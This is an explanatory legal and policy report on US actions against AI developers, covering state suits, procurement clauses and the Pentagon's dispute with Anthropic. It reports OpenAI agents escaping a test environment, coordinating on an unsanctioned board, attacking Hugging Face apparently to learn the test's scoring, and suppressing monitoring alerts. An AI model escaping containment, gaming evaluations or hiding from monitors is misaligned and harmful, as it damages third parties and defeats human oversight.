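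The FTC could use the marketing materials to argue that the companies exaggerated their models' safety, and the records on safeguards to argue that their precautions were weak enough to be an unfair practice. It has long treated careless data security as unfair, but the victims in those cases were mostly customers whose data the company held. If a model broke into a stranger's computers, the FTC would have to identify consumers who were injured or likely to be.

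FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test that results in a hack. Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus* notes that the investigation could still end without a case. Axios reported in late October that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic had warned of significant costs and possible changes to its models' design.

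### The state suits over ChatGPT

Florida sued first, on 1 June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state wants damages and up to $10,000 for each violation, and it wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable.

According to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, Florida claims that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, even for children, and failed to warn of its dangers. The state also accuses the company of aiding mass shooters, including one who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI denies that its products are connected to that shooting.

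On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for a federal law, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

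OpenAI answered that no system is perfect, that it had added protections for younger users, and that it wanted to work with states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026)).

The states also want to control research that has little to do with ChatGPT's effects on teenagers. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) says they want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Florida has asked for a temporary injunction to stop the company's frontier work unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

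These requests would go further than any state frontier law, and they will be hard to win. An injunction must address the violation the state proved and be clear enough for the company to know how to obey it. There is no agreed test of whether a model is aligned with human values. A judge could more easily order warnings, age checks or changes to advertising. A settlement could go further, because a company can agree to terms a court would not impose.

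### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's case concerns how OpenAI tests its models. In July, agents that had escaped an OpenAI test environment attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in an investigation published in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

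OpenAI said that "no human directed" the agents' actions. That makes the federal law against hacking a poor fit, since it mainly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead targeted OpenAI's precautions and its public statements about them.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, lists two statutes on its title page. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the core of the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public authorities act against a public nuisance.

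The title page of California's complaint against OpenAI does not list SB 53, but some of the alleged facts overlap with that law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). SB 53 could still play a part in the case because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a violation of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice.

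The deception claim is that OpenAI's conduct did not match its assurances. The company told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from those models, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the nuisance claim is that unsafe testing puts so many companies, public bodies and internet users at risk that the testing's benefits to society cannot justify it.

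Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to test more safely, remove the danger, return money it obtained through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted every misleading statement to a customer. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants by counting each misleading communication separately.

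OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the company also denies stonewalling the state's investigation and says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

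California disputes that the problem is under control. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes an alleged escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. The company's systems detected it within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before a human intervened. Not all of the 80 incidents were successful attacks, according to the article.

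The deception claim looks stronger than the nuisance claim because it does not require the state to show that the attack did much damage. A public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. For the nuisance claim, the state therefore relies heavily on other incidents and on the risk of worse ones. OpenAI has also warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it harder for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen one.

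Other developers face such claims too. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups asked the same court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents at several of the companies. Private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In 2023 California's Supreme Court made this easier for advocacy groups by accepting that staff time diverted to fighting a harmful practice can count as such a loss.

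### Safety promises as evidence

A company can be liable for deception even if no law required it to make the promise it broke. A statement that it "takes safety seriously" is too vague to disprove, but lawyers can check a promise of continuous monitoring against the company's records. They would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is easier if the developer used it to win their trust. A broken promise can also support a negligence claim. The Lines suit includes a claim of "negligent undertaking", the theory that a company must use reasonable care once it takes on the job of protecting others.

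Deception claims therefore add to the reason that SB 53 already gives large developers to word their frameworks vaguely.

The effect on incident reports is more complicated, because a developer that looks for problems and discloses them gives the state more evidence to cite against it. On 16 September OpenAI published a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Two months later, the state cited some of the company's own disclosures in its complaint. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that these included OpenAI's discovery that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

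Developers also take a risk by staying silent, because leaving out an important fact can be deceptive. The complaint criticises OpenAI's lack of transparency and notes that the company had publicly reported only 27 losses of control. A developer that hides an incident may also have to reveal it later under subpoena. The threat of deception claims therefore probably discourages specific promises more than it discourages incident reports. California's rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, but this protection does not cover a company's admissions about what went wrong.

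### Delay and causation

Most of these cases begin after something has gone wrong. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and the case could take years. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the case could still lead to better monitoring of agents, and that the evidence OpenAI has to hand over could provide a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that the public may learn much less if the two sides settle before trial.

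Proving causation is a particular problem in suits for damages. Reuters counts more than 30 private suits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). To win on that theory, a plaintiff would probably have to show that a report would have led the police to act in time. OpenAI can also argue that the shooter's own decision caused the deaths.

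The cause of the Hugging Face attack is much clearer because the company's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. If a criminal used a model to help make a weapon, the evidence might be far weaker. The victims would have to identify the model and show that the criminal could not have made the weapon without it. Even if they won, the developer might not have enough money to compensate them all.

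States that sue under consumer protection law can usually win an order or a fine without proving that the company injured a particular person. More of these suits may follow. In June, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI over its business practices and effects on users (Lyn, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, 2026). After the July attack, 15 states besides California demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. But the attorneys general do not seem to think their existing powers are enough. In September, California Attorney General Bonta and a bipartisan group of his counterparts urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

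## How do government contracts act as rules for AI?

The federal government can set rules for AI developers without new legislation by putting conditions in its contracts to buy their models. Developers have to accept the conditions to get the contracts. Civilian agencies have mainly used these conditions to protect government data, test models and discourage political bias. The Pentagon has used them to remove developers' own limits on what the military may do with a model.

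### Why a buyer can make rules

Federal agencies spend roughly $750 billion a year on contracts, and the president can tell them what terms to demand. Many agencies buy commercial software through the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers maintained by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. In August 2025 GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the catalogue, which also made them available to state and local governments, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. One change to the catalogue's terms can therefore affect several leading developers at once. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) notes that suppliers get 60 days to accept a change or lose their place in the catalogue.

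Contract terms can also be easier to enforce than the state frontier laws. An agency can withhold payment or cancel the contract. If a company knowingly bills the government while breaking a term that matters to payment, the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows about the breach can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

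The president's power to set contract terms has limits. A 1949 statute lets the president set policies for economical and efficient purchasing. Several appeals courts blocked President Biden's vaccine mandate for contractors' staff because it had too little to do with that aim. Conditions on how a model behaves are easier to defend because they concern the product the government is buying. But a later administration can drop these conditions as easily as the current one added them.

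| Document | What it governs | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | Agencies' own use of AI | In force; safeguards for high-impact uses were due by 3 April 2026 |
| Memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025) | How agencies buy AI | In force for purchases that agencies advertised from 30 September 2025, and for later renewals |
| Executive Order 14319 (July 2025) | Accuracy and neutrality of the language models that agencies buy | In force |
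| Memorandum M-26-04 (December 2025) | Contract terms that carry out Order 14319 | In force; expires on 11 December 2027 unless the White House extends it |
| GSA clause 552.239-7001 (September 2026) | Data, testing and accuracy in GSA contracts for language models | In effect since 19 October 2026; formal rulemaking to follow |
| Pentagon AI strategy memorandum (January 2026) | Military AI, including the any lawful use clause | In force; officials had until 8 July 2026 to add the clause to contracts |

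### How civilian agencies may use AI

The three numbered memoranda come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Its director, Russell Vought, signed them. The first, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to apply special safeguards to their own "high-impact" uses of AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to services, or that affects critical infrastructure or sensitive government assets.

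Fifteen kinds of AI use count as high-impact unless an official explains in writing why they do not. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding who can receive benefits, assessing visa applicants and choosing which federal employees to hire or dismiss.

Before deploying AI for a high-impact use, an agency must test the system and write an impact assessment. Someone who did not work on the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, keep suitable human oversight and collect feedback. People harmed by a decision should be able to appeal to a human where appropriate. If the agency cannot meet these requirements, it must stop using the AI. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work, but must normally publish a summary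 of the waiver.

The phrase "principal basis" leaves agencies some discretion. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to summarise applications. If caseworkers read each application and reach their own decisions, the use is probably not high-impact. If they nearly always follow the model's recommendation, the use is high-impact, even though a human signs every decision. An applicant would struggle to find out how the office uses the model, and the memorandum gives the public no enforceable rights.

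Much of this approach predates President Trump's second term. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the 2025 memorandum kept the chief AI officers and governance boards that the Biden administration had introduced and the inventories of AI uses it had expanded.

### What agencies demand from vendors

M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), turns some of these aims into contract terms. Agencies must permanently bar vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial models, unless the agency explicitly agrees. Agencies must be able to test a product regularly on data that the vendor has not seen. Contracts must also make it practical to switch vendors, for example by letting the agency move its data elsewhere. The memorandum exempts common products in which AI plays a small part,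 such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, added conditions on the content of models' answers. Agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first is that a model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is that its developer must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

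*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) explains how to put the principles into contracts. It requires agencies to ask for the developer's usage policy, technical documentation, user guides and a way to report biased answers. An agency with greater concerns can ask about the model's hidden instructions, its content filters and the results of bias tests. It can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with any other government's rules, which would include those of a state such as Colorado. If a vendor breaks the principles and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract.

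Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) sent instructions to its buyers in May. Deciding whether a model is neutral is harder. Vought suggests comparing a model's answers to pairs of political questions but sets no passing score, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### The GSA clause

GSA first proposed a much more demanding clause than the one it adopted. The March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". It would also have prohibited AI components from foreign companies and covered AI tools that contractors used in their own work for the government.

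After objections from industry, GSA published a narrower version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that this version limited the licence to the work described in each contract and replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for American systems.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. It covers only purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains. The clause replaces the detailed rules on ideology with a requirement that the vendor make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that gives accurate and objective answers.

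The clause still gives the government considerable control. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that agencies can run their own tests and suspend a model at any time. Vendors have seven days to report any change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the final text also gives vendors 72 hours to report security incidents that may affect government data and requires them to disclose changes they made to satisfy a foreign government. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service.

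Critics welcomed most of the changes. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the changes showed how unworkable the unbiased AI requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase officials could apply to whatever they dislike.

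GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that takes effect before the usual public rulemaking. GSA can therefore use the clause now and revise it after another round of comments.

### The Pentagon's any lawful use clause

The OMB memoranda do not apply to national security systems, which include those used for intelligence work and military command. The Pentagon sets most of its own terms for these systems. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued three memoranda on AI and related technology. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes them as a plan to adopt AI at "wartime speed". The main memorandum sets out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. Hegseth gave purchasing officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language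 into every contract for AI services.

Before the 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon had no standard contract term allowing any lawful use of a model. Like civilian agencies, it generally bought commercial software under the seller's usual licence, unless the licence conflicted with federal law or the buyer's needs. A developer's usage policy could therefore become part of the contract, and officials had to negotiate any exceptions. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Under the memorandum, the military may instead do anything lawful with a model unless the contract specifically limits it. Anthropic refused these terms, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

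Hegseth also wanted to change what counts as responsible AI. Dallas Express' *Supercharging Innovation at the War Department* (2026) reports that he used the memorandum to tell buyers to prefer "objective, mission-first" models without ideological constraints. Many people will use the models these contracts supply. The month before the memorandum, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial models to its 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

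### What the clause removes

A developer can limit the use of a model in several ways, and an any lawful use clause does not affect them all equally.

| Limit | How it works | Effect of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer lists forbidden uses and can cut off customers who ignore the list | The policy no longer restricts lawful government use |
| Specific contract term | Both sides agree to a limit, and either can complain of a breach | The limit survives if the parties write it into the contract as an exception |
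| Filter | Separate software blocks certain requests or answers | The filter stays unless the contract requires the developer to change it |
| Trained refusal | The developer trains the model to decline certain requests | The model may still refuse until the developer retrains it |

Suppose an officer asks a model to find weak points in an enemy's air defences, and the developer's usage policy forbids help with targeting. Once the developer has accepted the clause, it cannot object to the request. But the model might still refuse, because signing a contract does not change the model's weights. The officer could rephrase the request, or the Pentagon could ask the developer for a version that refuses less often. Whether the developer has to supply one depends on the rest of the contract.

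GSA's March draft prohibited refusals based on a vendor's policies but also said that vendors did not have to retrain their models. A vendor could have complied by switching off a filter or changing the model's instructions, but if the refusal came from training, the two provisions would have been hard to reconcile.

### The terms other developers accepted

The public knows only parts of the Pentagon's agreements on classified work. OpenAI published extracts from its agreement in February 2026 and announced changes to it a few days later. Google has not published its terms, but The Information, a technology news site, described them in April. In February, xAI agreed to allow all lawful uses but did not publish a contract. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) had already noted the Pentagon's plan to put xAI's Grok on both classified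 and unclassified networks.

| | OpenAI | Google (as reported) | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic permission | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful uses |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data | Not intended for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | No specific limit made public |
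| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Not intended for them without appropriate human oversight | No specific limit made public |
| Safeguards | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud and controls its own safeguards | Google helps to adjust filters at the government's request | Not public |

In May the Pentagon announced a wider set of agreements for classified networks, with companies including SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. It described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" but did not publish the contracts.

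The most important difference between OpenAI's and Google's terms may be who controls the safeguards. A filter works immediately, but if the Pentagon broke a written limit in a secret operation, the developer might never find out, and a court might not hear the case for years. OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its filters and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. Google reportedly agreed to help change its filters, and its contract gives it no veto over lawful military decisions.

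OpenAI's written limits on weapons are weaker than they may appear because they largely repeat existing rules. The company argued that its contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so today's standards would still apply if the Pentagon later relaxed them. The published extracts cite the Pentagon's weapons directive by date, which supports this reading. But the contract also allows "all lawful purposes", and the Pentagon could argue that this means whatever is lawful when the technology is used.

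### What "lawful" leaves open

No federal statute or treaty binding the United States bans autonomous weapons as such. The laws of war still apply, so attackers must distinguish between fighters and civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The most specific American rules are in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which the department last substantially revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

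The directive requires designs that let commanders use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. For example, a commander could send a drone to find and destroy radar sites in a certain area and let it select the targets. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. Some defensive systems, such as those that protect ships from missiles, do not need the senior review.

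The directive is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress, although it has to notify Congress of changes. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. GovCIO reports that the January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI unless a statute imposes it. It is unclear whether the board could waive requirements in the weapons directive, which has its own waiver procedure. Either way, a contract that allows all lawful uses gives a developer little protection against a change in Pentagon policy.

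Surveillance law has a different gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar records collected from apps. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought such data and did not think *Carpenter* required it to get a warrant. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never passed it.

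AI makes this gap more important. A list of a million phones' movements is of limited use if analysts have to read it themselves. A model could match those movements with purchases, web browsing and public posts to build a profile of each person. Each purchase of data might be lawful even if the result looked like mass surveillance. OpenAI's revised terms cover commercially acquired personal data, so they may go further than the law. However, they restrict only intentional surveillance, and the government would normally make the first decision about whether a programme fits that description.

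### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that elected officials and their appointees should decide how the military uses its tools. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut funding or change the law, but the public has no say over an AI company's usage policy. A company that makes missiles does not choose their targets. Commanders also need to know that a system will work in an emergency, without waiting for a vendor's staff to interpret a policy. If several companies had different rules, the military might have to change its plans depending on which model it was using. And the clause does not permit war crimes or illegal spying, because a contract cannot override the law.

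Developers who want limits reply that the military knows what a missile is for and tests it for that purpose, but can put a general-purpose model to uses that nobody has tested. The developer may know better than the buyer when its model makes mistakes. It also often keeps running and updating the model after the sale, so it remains involved in how the customer uses it. Companies can normally choose what to sell, and a limit in a contract takes effect only if the government agrees to it. Officials who find a limit unacceptable can buy from someone else.

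The Pentagon's democratic argument would be stronger if Congress had set the rules, but Hegseth introduced the clause by memorandum, and officials can apply it in classified programmes that voters cannot see. The developers' argument is strongest for uses that depend on a model's reliability, such as choosing targets. It is weaker for surveillance, where a model may work well and the objection is to the government's purpose. Engineers have no special authority to judge that purpose, though they can still refuse to take part.

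## Could the Pentagon lawfully exclude Anthropic?

As of December 2026, the Pentagon can lawfully keep Anthropic's models out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. It cannot bar those contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business, and other agencies cannot carry out President Trump's order to drop the company's products. These limits come from two court rulings on different parts of the dispute. In August a federal judge in California held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a different statute.

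Nobody disputed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The cases were about whether it could also label an American company a national security risk and make other companies stop using its products.

### From contract talks to a ban

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of how the relationship broke down is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. By January 2026, the usage policy for Claude Gov, the Pentagon's version, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

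In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the same two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

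On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without Anthropic's usage limits. Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

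At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

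Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes the next day. Anthropic received both letters on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

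### The threat to compel supply

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The 1950 law lets the government require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers'. It is less clear that the government could have used the law to rewrite a supplier's terms. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model as before, since the two limits existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

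The threat later mattered as evidence. Judge Lin reasoned that compelling supply would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which was inconsistent with a genuine belief that the company might sabotage its model. This reasoning is persuasive if the Pentagon feared sabotage, because an army would be very unlikely to force a suspected saboteur to equip it. It is less persuasive if the Pentagon's concern was that a valuable product came with conditions, because a government might sensibly want either to remove the conditions or to stop depending on the product.

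### Two statutes with different wording

Congress passed the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it worried that foreign spies and other hostile groups could plant faulty or malicious parts in military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It defines supply chain risk more broadly and gives civilian agencies the power as well.

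| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Who can use the power | The defense secretary and a few other defence officials | The head of any executive agency, for that agency's purchases |
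| What the power reaches | Technology for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology products and services more generally |
| Main steps | Consult purchasing officials; find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available; explain this to Congress | Obtain a joint recommendation from the agency's purchasing and information chiefs; make similar written findings; notify Congress |
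| Warning to the company | The statute does not require one | Normally required first, with 30 days to respond; an agency can delay it for an urgent national security interest |
| Where the company can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

There were two cases because the two designations are challenged in different courts, as the last row shows. A challenge to a section 3252 designation starts in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic filed that challenge in San Francisco, along with its objections to Trump's and Hegseth's posts (Mondaq, *Two Courts, Two Postures*). A challenge to the other designation goes directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*), so that court was not reviewing Judge Lin's decisions.

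Neither statute supports everything Hegseth announced. Just Security described section 3252 as a narrow power to protect the most sensitive military systems and argued that his statements went far beyond it. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised his ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. He had not withdrawn the ban by August.

### The two rulings

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. The D.C. Circuit ruled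 for the Pentagon on 25 September.

| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What was under review? | Trump's and Hegseth's posts, and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No. The statute is about hostile, covert acts | Yes. The statute covers manipulation of a product, whatever the motive |
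| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No. The cause was a contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic deserve a warning first? | Yes. The government showed no urgency | No. A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Were less intrusive measures available? | The Pentagon did not show that it had considered any | Hegseth could reasonably prefer a clean break |
| Did procedural faults matter? | Yes. They affected central safeguards | No. They were harmless |
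| Result | Designation cancelled; permanent injunction | Exclusion stands |

Some of these answers differ because they rest on different statutes. The answers on speech and advance warning are harder to reconcile because they concern the same constitutional rights and largely the same events.

### Does a supply chain risk require a bad motive?

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating its design and operation. The majority considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They had "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble and "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusion that it had no bad motive. But the majority read section 4713 as not requiring a bad motive, unlike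 section 3252.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that she read "or otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, which include sabotage and malicious changes. A general phrase at the end of a list usually covers things similar to the listed ones, so Henderson would have limited the phrase to deceptive or deliberately subversive conduct. She warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that in good faith enforced lawful restrictions officials disliked.

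The wording supports the majority well. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" where the older statute has "adversary" and "subvert". The newer list also includes extracting data, which a company can do without malice. The definition uses "manipulate" a second time, to describe the effect on the product, and there the word does not clearly imply bad intent.

The consequences of the majority's reading are a stronger argument for Henderson's position. National Law Review points out that a software company can cut off a subscriber who does not pay, and that a developer can change an application through an update. Either could count as a supply chain risk under the majority's reading. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the decision for expanding the definition of supply chain risk and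 leaving contractors uncertain.

The statute also requires an agency to find that the risk is significant, that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority applied the last requirement leniently, accepting that checking each use of Claude separately would have been slow, costly and uncertain. Anthropic argued that just ending its contracts would have protected the Pentagon without labeling the company a threat. The majority doubted that the label had done extra harm, noting that Anthropic's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion.

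Judge Lin was stricter about the same requirement in section 3252. Hegseth had told six congressional committees that nothing less intrusive would work, but his letters discussed no alternatives. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, although Pentagon rules assign the task to the department's intelligence chief. An official outside the negotiations might have reached a different conclusion.

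### Was it punishment for speech?

The government may refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes, but it generally may not punish a company for criticising it. The courts disagreed about which of these had happened.

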